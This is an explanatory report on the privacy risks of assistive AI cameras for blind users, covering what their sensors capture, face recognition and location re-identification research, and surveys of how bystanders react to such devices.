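# Privacy and security risks of assistive AI devices that record continuously in public

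## Assistive devices that film in public, and whom they affect

An assistive device is a phone app, phone accessory or wearable that helps a disabled person do a task. Many recent ones rely on a camera. A blind or low-vision person points or wears the camera, software or a remote helper interprets the image, and the person hears the result as speech or sound. Guiding someone down an unfamiliar street usually requires the camera, satellite positioning (GPS) and the phone's motion sensors to run for the whole walk. Continuous capture means that the sensors keep running through a task without a separate command for each image, whether or not the device stores anything.

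Most of the privacy problems with assistive devices that film in public arise because they record strangers who never agreed to it, and because their users often cannot check what has been recorded. Many people might want such a device. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies, cites World Health Organization figures of about 43 million blind people and 295 million with moderate to severe visual impairment.

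### The kinds of device

The simplest kind describes a photograph on request. With Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app, the user photographs a menu or a shirt, hears a description and can ask follow-up questions. Lookout, an Android app that Google recommends for sorting mail and unpacking groceries, works similarly.

A live video call allows more back-and-forth. With one tap, a Be My Eyes user reaches a sighted volunteer or a company's customer service agent, who watches through the phone's camera and talks the user through the task. Be My Eyes (2026) lists reading labels, finding the way in unfamiliar places and troubleshooting devices among the uses. An AI model can also take the helper's place. According to Google's *Gemini Live*, people who talk to Google's assistant can share their camera with it. Google has announced an addition called Guided Vision for people who cannot see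 the screen. According to Android Authority, a voice will tell the user to reframe, pan across the space or centre an object. Without such help, a blind person may not know what is in the picture, whether that is a food label or a stranger's face. Photo describers and video calls are both visual assistance services, in which a person or an AI model describes images or live video that a blind user sends.

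Some navigation apps run on a phone worn on the chest, which points the camera forward and leaves both hands free. A current example is Mobilio, by Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade at Harvard. It uses the camera, GPS, motion sensors and, on phones that have one, a LiDAR scanner, which measures distance with laser light. A vision model identifies the walkable path, and beeps from the left or right steer the user along it. The app runs entirely on the phone. Fourteen blind or visually impaired people tried it with a white cane. On an outdoor path they took 13% less time on average than with Google Maps and a cane, according to Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026). On an obstacle course they made 41% fewer contacts with their surroundings but took about 17% longer. Mobilio is not yet a product. *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, from Harvard's engineering school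 (SEAS), describes plans to test it further and commercialise it.

Clip-on cameras run on dedicated hardware. The best-known, OrCam MyEye, is about the size of a finger, weighs 22.5 grams and attaches magnetically to a glasses frame. It reads printed text aloud, and a more advanced version also recognises faces. In 2023 it cost between $4,000 and $6,000.

Smart glasses that pair with a phone put the camera in an ordinary consumer product. ScribeMe, an app by a blind 20-year-old from Cairo, runs on phones and Meta's glasses. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, a Reuters report (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026), describes how the developer's sister, who is also blind, used it on safari in Kenya. She heard a running commentary on which animals were nearby, how far away they were and what they were doing.

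Other disabled people also use devices that record. Captioning devices for deaf people have microphones that pick up whoever is speaking nearby, and some memory aids take photographs throughout the wearer's day. These devices raise many of the same questions, though they capture sound or build a long archive of pictures instead of a live view of the street.

### How the devices developed

Blind travellers long relied on the white cane and the guide dog, and both remain in wide use. According to Zandi and colleagues, the first electronic aids could detect an object 80 centimetres ahead but could not identify it. Image recognition came later, first on remote servers and then on the phone itself. Microsoft's SenseCam, a wearable camera from the 2000s, was intended for people with memory loss. It hung around the neck and took a photograph whenever its sensors registered a change in light, temperature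 or movement, so that the wearer could go through the day's pictures afterwards. OrCam launched its reading camera in 2013 and began selling it commercially in 2015, the year Be My Eyes opened its volunteer service. The Be My Eyes company timeline dates Be My AI to March 2023 and a partnership with Meta to September 2024. In its April newsletter, Be My Eyes (2026) told wearers of Meta's glasses that they could call a group of trusted contacts, or a company, by voice alone.

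Be My Eyes counted 250,000 blind and low-vision users in October 2020 and 500,000 in May 2023. In March 2026 it announced more than 1 million, along with over 10 million volunteers. The earlier milestones counted sign-ups, so the latest one probably does not measure weekly use. ScribeMe has thousands of users in 140 countries, according to Reuters. Envision, which makes an app and glasses for blind people, says it reaches nearly a million people. In *All we had, as far as we could* (2026), its founders announced that development will stop on December 31, 2026 unless they find a partner. The online features would then wind down, and a final update would move as many functions as possible onto users' own devices. Buyers risk losing any feature that depends on a company's servers if the company shuts them down.

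The numbers for chest-worn navigation are far lower. Zandi and colleagues cite an earlier review of 75 navigation systems, none of which had got past the prototype stage. A few independent developers offer navigation apps directly to users. The developer of *EyeGuide Vision*, which gives navigation help offline, recommends a chest strap to people who find it difficult to hold the phone. Still, most of what is known about continuous recording while walking comes from small trials.

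### Why walking needs a camera that stays on

Asking an app about street hazards is harder than asking about a food label. The label stays still, and the user knows it is there, chooses when to ask, and loses only a few seconds if the first photograph is blurred. Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InSight*, began designing their chest-worn navigation app by following a blind man along an unfamiliar 500-metre route. He was using BlindSquare, an app that announces nearby streets and places from map data, when he walked into an e-scooter that his cane had missed and nearly fell. Maps do not show parked scooters, and he could hardly have asked about an object he did not know was there. He also used Be My AI in daily life, but it required him to stop and hold up the phone.

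The camera can also help locate the user. GPS is typically wrong by several metres, and by tens of metres between tall buildings, which is enough to place an instruction on the wrong side of a crossing. A sighted pedestrian corrects the error by looking around, and InSight can do so by matching the camera's view against a street map.

A chest-worn phone that analyses two frames a second would process 7,200 frames during an hour's walk. *AI Guide Dog* (Jadhav, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a chest-worn system, cites an average walking speed of 0.72 metres a second for visually impaired people. At that speed, the user would move 36 centimetres between frames. Someone who requested a description once a minute would walk 43 metres between answers.

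Continuous capture can run at different frame rates. InSight's on-phone detector can handle 33 frames a second, but by default the app speaks only once every three seconds, so about a hundred frames may go through the model for each sentence the user hears. When a server does the analysis, it returns results for roughly one frame every three seconds. Zheng and colleagues tested both versions with 21 visually impaired participants, and the slower server version did better, with 86% of walks ending within five metres of the destination. The server ran stronger models, so the result does not show that fewer frames work as well as many, but it does show that designers can ask how many frames a task needs before defaulting to the camera's full rate.

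### Sensing, analysing, storing and transmitting

People who object to a camera usually say it is "recording" them. The word covers four separate operations, and a device can perform some without the others.

Sensing means capturing a frame with the camera and holding it in the phone's working memory. Analysing means extracting information from that frame, such as the presence of a bicycle two metres away in the eleven o'clock direction. Storing means saving the frame, or anything derived from it, somewhere it will remain after working memory is cleared; retention is how long it stays there. Transmitting means sending the frame or derived data off the device.

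A camera can be always on without storing anything. For example, an app can analyse a frame, speak a warning and overwrite the frame when the next one arrives. OrCam's early devices interpreted what the camera saw without recording sound or images. SenseCam, by contrast, had room for more than 2,000 photographs a day, and wearers of later models typically stored up to 4,000. It did not identify what was in the photographs, and it kept them on the device until its owner uploaded them to a computer. A video call to a volunteer transmits everything the camera sees, and whether a copy survives depends on whether the volunteer or the service records the call.

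InSight's two modes show how finely a designer can divide these operations. By default the app uses on-device processing, so the phone analyses the camera images itself and they never leave it. If the user switches on cloud processing, the phone streams frames to a server, which here belongs to the research team rather than a company. Even then, the depth map, a picture of how far away each surface is, stays on the phone. The server sends back the names and outlines of objects, and the phone works out the distances. Whether the server deletes each frame after use is a separate decision, which neither the user nor a passer-by can check from the street.

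The same care applies to the phrase "no images stored". An app might discard all 7,200 frames from the hour's walk and still keep the GPS track, the list of spoken announcements and a crash report that happens to contain a picture. A reviewer has to ask the four questions about each kind of data separately, because the answers for the camera frames may not hold for the rest.

### The people and organisations involved

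The user is the person who carries or wears the device. A bystander is anyone else the device captures, including friends and shop staff as well as strangers. Some devices detect bystanders deliberately. InSight announces seven categories of things by default, including "person", because a blind pedestrian needs to know when somebody is in the way. InSight only has to detect that a person is there, whereas a device with face recognition is meant to tell its user who the person is.

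The device maker builds the hardware or writes the app and chooses the default settings. The AI provider runs the model that interprets the images, and may be a different company. Be My AI, for example, first used OpenAI's GPT-4. Calls from glasses involve more parties. When a wearer of Meta's glasses asks to call a trusted contact through Be My Eyes, Meta's assistant interprets the spoken command, Be My Eyes provides the calling service, and the contact watches the video. A bystander who wanted a copy of the footage deleted would have trouble finding out whom to ask.

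Human reviewers look at images afterward, to label them for training or to check a model's answers. They differ from volunteers, whom the user has called and can hear. Researchers collect recordings to study or improve the devices, and they sometimes add cameras. In the InSight trials, an experimenter also filmed, so anyone who passed was in view of two cameras. Finally, attackers may get images or location data by stealing the phone, intercepting the connection or breaking into a server.

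### A phone on the chest compared with glasses

Much of the recent evidence on how bystanders react to wearable cameras, including surveys, concerns smart glasses, and only some of it applies to a phone on a lanyard. Zheng and colleagues mount the phone in plain view on a magnetic neck bracket. A passer-by can easily see it but cannot tell whether it is guiding its owner, filming, or only hanging there. Smart glasses look much like other glasses, and a person across the street may never notice that they contain a camera. Complaints about hidden filming therefore apply more to glasses than to the phone.

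A phone worn on the chest gives bystanders a less visible sign that its camera is running than Meta's glasses do. The glasses have a small light on the front that is meant to signal capture. Current phones show a coloured dot on the screen while an app uses the camera, but bystanders cannot see it when the rear camera faces the street, because the screen lies against the user's chest. The camera in the glasses sits at eye height and turns with the head, while the phone's turns with the torso and is roughly level with the faces of small children and seated people. A user can put a phone away on request, but a low-vision user may need the glasses to see.

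A white cane suggests to bystanders why someone is wearing either device, but not what happens to the images. All 21 participants in the InSight trials used a cane, but many people with low vision don't. In *Participant Evaluation of Headworn Camera vs. Smartphone Camera*, Weiland, Zhou and colleagues compared the two camera types with five participants, two of whom used neither cane nor guide dog. They measured walking speed, and neither camera was better for everyone. Walking speeds don't show what passers-by noticed. Until someone tests that, findings about glasses are a fair guide to whether people will object to a chest-worn phone because of storage or face recognition, but a poor guide to whether they will object because they hadn't noticed the camera.

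## Listing what the sensors record and what it reveals

People need a list of what an assistive device records before they can argue sensibly about whether it records too much. A table with one row per sensor is enough to start. For each sensor, the designer or reviewer notes how often it takes a reading, what the reading contains, and what a curious person could infer from it about bystanders and the user. The inferences take the most thought because some data, such as a column of coordinates, looks harmless until someone plots it on a map.

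It also helps to note which function would stop working without each sensor. If nobody can name one, the sensor should probably be off. A phone's permission screens can't replace this list. They cover the camera, microphone and location, but an Android app can read the accelerometer and gyroscope at ordinary sampling rates without requesting permission.

### AI Guide Dog's sensors

AI Guide Dog, a chest-worn navigation system from Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful example because Jadhav and colleagues describe its data in detail. Eight people, mostly graduate students and tech interns, collected the data. They wore black glasses, hung an iPhone 13 near the chest on a lanyard and walked slowly around Pittsburgh, Seattle and the San Francisco Bay Area, filming clips of two to ten minutes. They recorded 57 hours of video, 32 indoors (libraries, a university hall, a grocery store) and 25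 on streets and in a park.

The camera took 30 frames a second. Every tenth of a second, the collection app also logged readings from the accelerometer (changes in speed), gyroscope (rotation), magnetometer (compass direction) and step counter. Outdoors, it added the GPS position and walking directions from Google Maps. Jadhav and colleagues don't mention recording sound, but a reviewer should still ask about it, since a phone's ordinary video recorder saves sound along with the picture.

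At 30 frames a second, 57 hours of video is about 6.2 million frames. For training, the team kept two frames a second, or about 410,000, and shrank each to a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale image. They report slightly fewer training examples, 392,580. Each example needs the five seconds of video before it, so the opening seconds of every clip probably yield none, which would explain at least part of the difference.

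The camera therefore took fifteen frames for every one used to train the model. The team used the motion data only to label turns. They compared compass readings half a second apart and labelled any change of more than five degrees as a turn, so that the model could learn to predict whether the walker would go left, right or straight on in the next second. The finished app makes its predictions without the motion sensors, so a developer who copied the collection app's sensor list into the product would log 36,000 unneeded readings an hour from each of those sensors.

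The inventory should also include anything the app sends to other services. AI Guide Dog's finished app analyses images on the phone, but for trips with a destination it uses Google's directions service, which works from a starting point and a destination. Google can therefore learn where the user is going without receiving any images.

### An hour's walk in numbers

From here on, the example is the hour's walk with a chest-worn phone that analyses two frames a second, or 7,200 in total, at the frame size AI Guide Dog used in training. Each frame has 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. At one byte per grey pixel, the whole walk comes to about 118 MB uncompressed. The phone also takes a GPS reading once a second.

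The table also shows what the other sensors would record if the app logged them. These entries assume AI Guide Dog's collection rate for the motion sensors and 16,000 samples a second for the microphone, which is enough to capture clear speech.

| Sensor | Readings in the hour | Recorded directly | Possible inferences about bystanders | Possible inferences about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7,200 frames | Grey pictures of the scene ahead | Build, clothing, company, sometimes identity | Route, surroundings, hands, papers in view |
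| Microphone | 57.6 million samples | Voices and street noise | What they said, their language, their names | Conversations, spoken destinations |
| GPS | 3,600 positions | Latitude, longitude, time | Where companions were | Home, workplace, clinic, routine |
| Compass | 36,000 | Direction the phone faces | Very little | Turns, the shape of the route |
| Accelerometer | 36,000 | Changes in speed along three axes | Very little | Gait, stumbles, travel by bus or car |
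| Gyroscope | 36,000 | Rotation about three axes | Very little | Turning, swaying |
| Step counter | 36,000 | Running total of steps | Very little | Pace, changes in mobility over months |

File size is a bad guide to sensitivity. An hour of speech-quality sound takes about 115 MB, nearly as much as the pictures. An hour of GPS data, at two eight-byte numbers a second, takes about 58 KB. The GPS log is one two-thousandth the size of the pictures, yet it may well reveal more about the user than all the pictures do.

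The camera needs two rows, one for the full-size image and one for the reduced image. A phone captures a much larger image and then shrinks it, so the sharp version is briefly in working memory. A standard high-definition frame has about 127 times as many pixels as the small grey one. If a crash report or a debugging option saves the frame before the software shrinks it, the 118 MB figure and the reassurance it gave no longer apply.

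### How much a small grey picture hides

Suppose the lens covers 60 degrees from side to side. At two metres, the picture shows a strip of street roughly 2.3 metres wide, and each of the 128 pixels covers about 1.8 centimetres. A face about 15 centimetres across is then eight pixels wide. At five metres it is three pixels wide, and nobody could identify it. At one metre it is about 17 pixels wide, and a friend of the person could probably recognise them, particularly from several frames. A pedestrian walking briskly towards the user would appear in about eight frames while moving from ten metres away to one metre away.

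Small print is illegible in the picture. Even if a bank letter filled its width, each pixel would cover 1.6 millimetres of paper, about half the height of a printed character. In an upright high-definition frame, the same characters would be about a dozen pixels high and easy to read.

Places remain much more recognisable. Shopfront lettering 40 centimetres high is still about nine pixels tall from five metres away, which is often legible, and the picture keeps the outlines of buildings, steps and crossings because the navigation model needs them. Although greyscale removes colour, the picture still shows how many people are in view, their build, the cut of their clothes and whether those clothes are light or dark. It also shows whether someone is pushing a pram or using a wheelchair.

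### Putting names to faces

Full-size video exposes bystanders far more. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes I-XRAY, a 2024 demonstration in which two Harvard students combined Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with the face search engine PimEyes and public databases. They identified strangers in public and retrieved their names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses. In several cases they approached the strangers and confirmed the details in conversation, without explaining how they had learned them. The demonstration showed that this was possible with consumer products, but not what share of passers-by an ordinary wearer could name, which must depend on how many of them have photographs online.

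Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the software so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To identify someone, the software compares the new list with those in a database, often by cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones.

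The size of the database matters as much as the quality of the software. A program that wrongly matches one in a million unrelated pairs of faces would hardly ever match a stranger to one of 200 friends of the user. The same program would return about a hundred wrong matches per search if it used 100 million photographs from the web. An inventory entry for face recognition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose faces the device compares against.

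In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* described an unreleased feature, internally called NameTag, in the glasses' companion app. When active, it would alert the wearer on recognising someone in view. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, the security researcher Buchodi (2026) took the app apart and found three face models, about 100 MB in all. Given a test photograph, the software detected the face, produced an embedding of 2,048 numbers, searched a database on the phone and, on a match, displayed the notification "Person Recognized".

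Buchodi acknowledged having to start the software by hand, and noted that a screen it needed was missing and that Meta's servers did not appear to send any identities to the test account. The software worked, but nothing showed that Meta was identifying anyone for ordinary users. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes an earlier statement in which Meta said that competitors offered this type of product and it did not. Meta removed the code a day after the first report, when the app was on more than 50 million phones, according to WIRED.

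The dispute continued after the removal. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, sued Meta in September over the unreleased software. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026), which may concern the same case, describes a claim that Meta took millions of photographs from the two networks without consent. If that is true, the faces came from people who never owned the glasses. Mangalam (2026) reports in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* that in October the US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey called the glasses "tailor-made" for invading privacy and gave the company until November 25 to answer.

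A match rate is missing for faces filmed on the move by a chest-worn phone, often half turned away or in bad light. It is bound to be lower than the rate for posed photographs. But one good frame among dozens is enough to make a bystander identifiable, and anyone who keeps the video can search it again with newer software. A cautious reviewer should assume that any stored full-size frame showing a clear face can be used to find that person's name.

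### Clothing, companions and place

People can also identify a bystander when the recording doesn't show the face clearly. A school uniform and a bus stop at ten past eight narrow the possibilities to a few dozen children, and a name badge narrows them to one. Companions help too, because someone who recognises one half of a couple can usually guess who the other is.

Repeated recording makes this worse, because users tend to walk the same routes at the same times, and so do many of the people they pass. If the app stored its frames, someone could match a man with a large dog across several days and build up a record of his mornings, even though he has never heard of the app. The location can also be sensitive. A picture of a woman going into an addiction clinic reveals something about her health, even though the app only needed to check whether the pavement was clear.

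The user's location log also contains information about other people. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measured how much of the predictability of a person's movements could come from other people's records alone. Acquaintances' records provided up to 94% of it, and the combined records of strangers who happened to visit the same places at similar times provided up to 85%. A single user's log would provide far less, but it would still reveal some of the routine of a friend who walks with the user every week.

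### Why a location log identifies its owner

Removing the user's name from a GPS log does not make it anonymous. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone records from one and a half million people. Each record placed a person near a particular antenna at a particular hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people in the data.

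To run the test, researchers pick four points at random from one person's record, for example near the station at eight on Monday or near the hospital at two on Thursday. They then count how many people in the dataset were in all four places at those hours. If the count is one, the four points are unique to that person. Researchers call the share of people for whom this happens the unicity of the dataset.

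A few points are enough to single someone out because each one rules out nearly everybody. Suppose one person in a thousand was near the station at eight. In a population of a million and a half, that leaves 1,500 people. If one in a thousand of those was also near the hospital on Thursday, only one or two remain. Real movements overlap more than this because neighbours often work and shop in the same places, so researchers have to measure unicity in real data.

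Critics objected that the datasets were too small. A person whose four points are unique among 1.5 million people might share them with others in a whole country. The health-data researcher Khaled El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a population of about 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of records on a million people to measure how quickly uniqueness falls as the sample grows. With three known points per person, 98% of people were unique in a sample of 100,000, and 93% were unique in the full million. They also found a flaw in El Emam's method, which assumed that each person was either unique or had exactly one other person who matched them. That assumption always yields the lowest possible estimate. Using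 a sample of 200,000 people and two known points, the method predicted that 30% of the full million would be unique, but the actual figure was about 70%.

Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. Because that estimate comes from a statistical model, they also calculated a lower bound. Uniqueness falls as a dataset grows, but each additional person lowers it by less than the one before, so a straight line extended from the end of the measured curve must run below the true curve. Four points would single out at least 22% of people by this method, and five points at least 87%. The gap between 22% and 93% is wide, but even 22% is much too high for anyone to call such data anonymous.

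To put a name to a unique trace, someone has to know the four points from elsewhere, perhaps from social media posts or from having been there. This is not very hard for the user of a navigation app, because the app's log is much more detailed than the phone records. The phone records located a person to within about a square kilometre once an hour, while GPS locates the user to within a few metres every second.

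A location log might start at the same front door each morning, stop at the same office from nine to five, and end every other Thursday with an hour at a building that maps label as an eye hospital. Anyone with the file would know where the user lives and works, something about the user's health, and where to find the user at 8:40 the next day. This predictability is a safety risk for a user who may not see a person waiting.

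*Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research in which someone who already had users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of them from just the two phone towers each person used most, probably the ones nearest those addresses. Farzanehfar and colleagues list other things researchers have predicted from location data, including income, age, sleeping hours and friendships. They also note that making the places and times less precise reduces the uniqueness of people's records only slowly.

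### Recognising the wearer from the video

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether footage from a wearable camera can identify its wearer, even though the camera points away from them. Their benchmark, *EgoPrivacy*, consists of short first-person clips recorded while other cameras filmed the wearer. A model received one clip and had to find another clip of the same wearer in a pool. A random guess would have been right about once in 175 tries.

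After training on labelled examples, the best model's first choice was right 81% of the time when the pool held other first-person clips, and 50% of the time when the pool showed the wearers from outside. The second kind of matching is more worrying because someone could use it to link an anonymous recording to security footage that shows the wearer's face. On household videos that the models had not trained on, the best scores fell to 72% and 45%.

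Models without special training were bad at identifying the wearer. Their first choice was right at most 5% of the time for first-person clips and 7% for outside views. The abstract of *EgoPrivacy* lists identity among the things that such models recover with 70–80% accuracy, but the detailed results don't support that figure for identity. The models got the wearer's age group right in up to 80% of clips, compared with 79% for always guessing the most common group. For gender they reached 73%, compared with 61% for the same strategy.

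These results only partly carry over to a walking user. The models focused heavily on the wearers' hands, which a phone worn on the chest may rarely capture, apart from the one holding the cane. A city also has far more than 175 candidates. And some of the 81% may reflect the background more than the person, if the same wearer filmed several clips in the same room. However, most of the tests used just eight frames per clip, and the device in the running example collects that many every four seconds, or 900 such sets in an hour.

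A user can also appear in someone else's recording. *Ego-Surfing* (2016) described a way to find a person in other people's first-person videos by using the motion of that person's own camera as a signature. The method was meant to help people find and manage recordings of themselves, but a stranger who obtained the camera's motion data could presumably run the same search.

### Working out where a picture was taken

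Deleting the GPS log does little to hide where the user has been if the pictures remain. In the same benchmark, a trained model's first choice came from the right location 89% of the time. InSight is designed to find the user's location in a similar way, by matching the camera's view to a street map.

Both had a set of known places to compare against. General-purpose AI models can also guess a location without one, from the language on signs, the style of the buildings, the road markings and the plants. Their accuracy depends heavily on the picture. A shop name and a house number may be enough to identify the address, while a blank wall reveals almost nothing. A recording of a walk is easier to locate than a single photograph, because the frames show a sequence of shops and crossings that few other streets share.

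Accuracy figures for working out location from footage go out of date within months as new models replace old ones, so a reviewer would learn more from a small test. Colleagues can film a short walk with the device, remove the GPS data and ask a current model where they were. The footage should be at the resolution the device stores, since large shop lettering is still legible at 128 pixels and may be enough for the model to identify the place.

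### Motion sensors and sound

Motion sensors can also reveal a route. If the step counter records 90 steps while the compass shows the user heading north, and then 40 while it shows them heading east, anyone who knows the user's usual stride length can sketch the walk. Small errors add up over an hour, but comparing the sketch with a street map corrects many of them, because people mostly turn at corners. Jadhav and colleagues found the compass better than GPS for determining a slow walker's direction. An app that switches off GPS but keeps logging steps and compass readings still records where its user goes.

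Regulators worry about more personal inferences. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), the French data protection authority's collection of positions from its G7 counterparts, repeats a European warning that accelerometer and gyroscope readings can reveal a wearer's mood, physical health or driving habits. It gives no accuracy figures, and some of these inferences are probably much better supported than others. Inferring mood takes many more assumptions than estimating walking pace, which follows almost directly from the step count. For a disabled user, the plausible concern is gradual change, such as a walking pace that drops over six months or more frequent stumbles, which might interest an insurer before the user has mentioned it to a doctor.

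The microphone captures people the camera never sees, including those behind the user and around the corner. It can pick up names, health complaints and card numbers that somebody reads out over the phone. It also picks up the device's own announcements. If the app says through a loudspeaker that the eye clinic is 50 metres ahead, a sound recording contains the destination even when the developer has deleted the map data. A navigation app that takes commands by touch does not need a microphone, and one that takes spoken commands needs it only while the user is speaking to it.

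### How using the app discloses a disability

Some of the most sensitive information in the inventory comes from account and app records rather than sensors. An account with a navigation service for blind people suggests that its holder is blind or has low vision, as do the download record, the subscription payment and a crash report that includes the app's name. A company can compile a list of disabled people and the times they go out without viewing any footage.

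Requests for help also disclose a disability. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults, five of whom were blind or had low vision, about how they use AI assistants. Participants tended to state a need instead of naming a diagnosis, such as by asking for a description suited to someone who cannot see. The assistant and the company that runs it can infer the disability from such a request.

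Participants often judged the two recipients differently, and could feel at ease telling a program that would not judge them but uneasy that a company kept a record of what they said. Assistants that remember earlier conversations make this problem worse, because a remark made while asking about medication can come up again in a conversation about dinner. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the memories without being asked, and 35% of the users had memories that contained health information.

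The apps on a phone can help identify its user. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* draws on data from 3.5 million people in 33 countries and treats the set of apps someone uses in a month as a fingerprint. Most people use the big messaging apps, so those do little to identify anyone. Few people use an obstacle detector for blind pedestrians, so it makes the set more distinctive, and it also reveals a disability.

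A database entry that reveals a user's disability can reach an advertiser or an employer years later. A white cane discloses a disability far more openly, but only to people on the same street, most of whom will have forgotten it by the evening. Some users with low vision carry no cane because they would rather not tell strangers, and the app may create the only record of their disability.

### Papers and screens in view

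A sighted person who films a room can notice a bank statement on the table and move the camera. A blind user may not know it is there. According to research that Taheri and colleagues cite, blind users can therefore only partly assess the risk of sharing a picture.

Continuous capture adds to the risk because the user no longer chooses when to record. A person who starts the app in the hallway and straps on the phone before leaving may film the morning's post, a pill box and an open laptop. At the till, the camera faces the card reader. On a bus, it may point straight at the next passenger's screen and record their messages. Most of this would be legible in full-size frames but not in the small grey frames of the running example, though a large hospital logo at the top of a letter might still be recognisable in those.

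Wearers who can see also misjudge what their cameras catch. CNIL describes a California class action alleging that Meta sent video from its glasses to contractors for human review. The suit followed reports that such workers could see nudity, sexual acts and people using the bathroom, often when the wearer did not realise anyone would look. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes a suit that accuses Meta of secretly storing private videos to train its AI, and that includes claims on behalf of people in front of the camera.

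In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, cited by Taheri and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if the images went to a technology company. These answers concern documents that users deliberately hold up to the camera, but a device that records continuously also captures letters that happen to be in view, such as one lying on a hall table, without the user deciding to show them.

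To find out what a device keeps in practice, a reviewer can leave a dummy bank letter, an expired payment card and an open laptop along the first few metres of a test walk, then look for images of them everywhere the device might have stored pictures, including crash reports.

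## Weighing the user's need against bystanders' objections

When an assistive camera captures a stranger's face, the designer can choose how much, if anything, the app tells its user about that person. From a single frame, the app could report that someone is two metres ahead, say that the person is looking toward the user, guess their age or mood, or give their name. These outputs differ in how much they help the user and how much they bother the stranger, so the designer has to decide on each one separately. Several research teams have asked users and bystanders what they would accept.

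### Information that users want and bystanders mind

*Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders* (Akter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 128 visually impaired and 136 sighted people in the United States. The sighted group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants imagined a social gathering where a visually impaired person wears glasses that describe the people nearby. Half of each group read about glasses that capture only the view ahead, and half about glasses that also capture the view behind the wearer.

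Participants rated eleven kinds of information from 1 to 5. One was distance, four concerned behaviour (what the person is doing, their expression, whether they are looking at the wearer and whether they are free to talk), and six concerned appearance (age, gender, ethnicity, height, weight and clothing). The visually impaired group rated how useful each would be, and the sighted group rated how comfortable they would be sharing it and how reasonable it was for the wearer to have it.

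| Information | Usefulness to users | Bystanders' comfort | Reasonable, according to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.64 | 4.44 | 4.38 |
| Behaviour | 3.78 | 3.63 | 3.47 |
| Appearance | 2.67 | 3.85 | 3.27 |

Distance causes little conflict, since users wanted to know it and bystanders were more comfortable sharing it than anything else. Appearance is also fairly easy to resolve because users had little interest in it. The main conflict is over behaviour, which users valued about as highly as distance but bystanders were least comfortable sharing. Yet bystanders thought it more reasonable for a blind person to know about their behaviour than their appearance, so they seem to have understood the need despite their discomfort.

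The conflict between visually impaired users and bystanders should not be exaggerated, since bystanders' average comfort was above the middle of the scale even for behaviour. The conflict was greatest over gaze. Visually impaired participants rated their comfort with learning whether someone was looking at them at 4.3, while bystanders rated their comfort with sharing this at 3.71. Bystanders were also somewhat less comfortable about gaze and activity when the glasses could see behind the wearer. Visually impaired participants were about equally comfortable either way, and some pointed out that a sighted person can turn around.

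Users had ethical reservations too. Several thought it improper to learn a stranger's weight, and some did not want to know a stranger's ethnicity in case it made them judge people. Both users and bystanders worried about mistakes. AI tools had estimated the age of one visually impaired participant, who was 21, at anywhere from 16 to 45. A trans bystander expected the glasses to get their gender wrong and give people more reasons to misgender them. A wrong guess can also embarrass a user who acts on it in front of the stranger.

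### What bystanders say once they have met the device

Because people find it hard to judge glasses they have only read about, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020) combined an online survey with a live trial in *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*. In the survey, they showed 206 people two videos and analysed 180 of the responses. The first video showed a blind person, wearing either a conspicuous head-mounted camera or smart glasses, walking past someone in a corridor. The second showed what the software reported about the passer-by. Participants answered many of the same questions after each video, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

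In the live trial, ten blind people wore smart glasses and walked along a 20-metre corridor towards sighted people, including 40 recruited participants. The glasses sent images to a server and spoke messages such as "15 feet, looking at you, male, 30s, on the left". These participants knew that a camera would be recording in the corridor, but not that the blind person would be wearing one. Afterwards, the sighted participants answered the questions, watched the video about the software and answered again.

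Before seeing that video, they strongly accepted the glasses using an image once to detect someone (2.6 on average). They had more mixed feelings about recording photos or video to improve the system, agreeing on average both that it was okay (1.0) and that it made them uncomfortable (1.0). Asking people only whether they accept a device will miss this discomfort. The difference between their views on using an image once and keeping it is a good reason for designers to avoid storing images where the task allows.

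Learning what the software inferred made people more wary. In the live trial, discomfort with blind people using the glasses rose after the second video. One participant who had been "okay" with the glasses said they would feel a little uncomfortable after realising how much the glasses collected. Online, the number who felt uncomfortable rose from 38 to 50 out of 180, a change too small to rule out chance. In both groups, people became less willing to let just anyone use the technology.

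Compared with the online participants who had watched the glasses videos, people in the live trial were more comfortable with the device detecting their presence and distance, but more opposed to it naming them to a blind person they did not know. Lee and colleagues caution that the encounter itself may not explain the difference. The live participants were 19 to 39 years old and came from a university campus, and the ten blind participants were 49 to 73. The trial also took place in a quiet corridor with one passer-by, which differs greatly from a crowded pavement.

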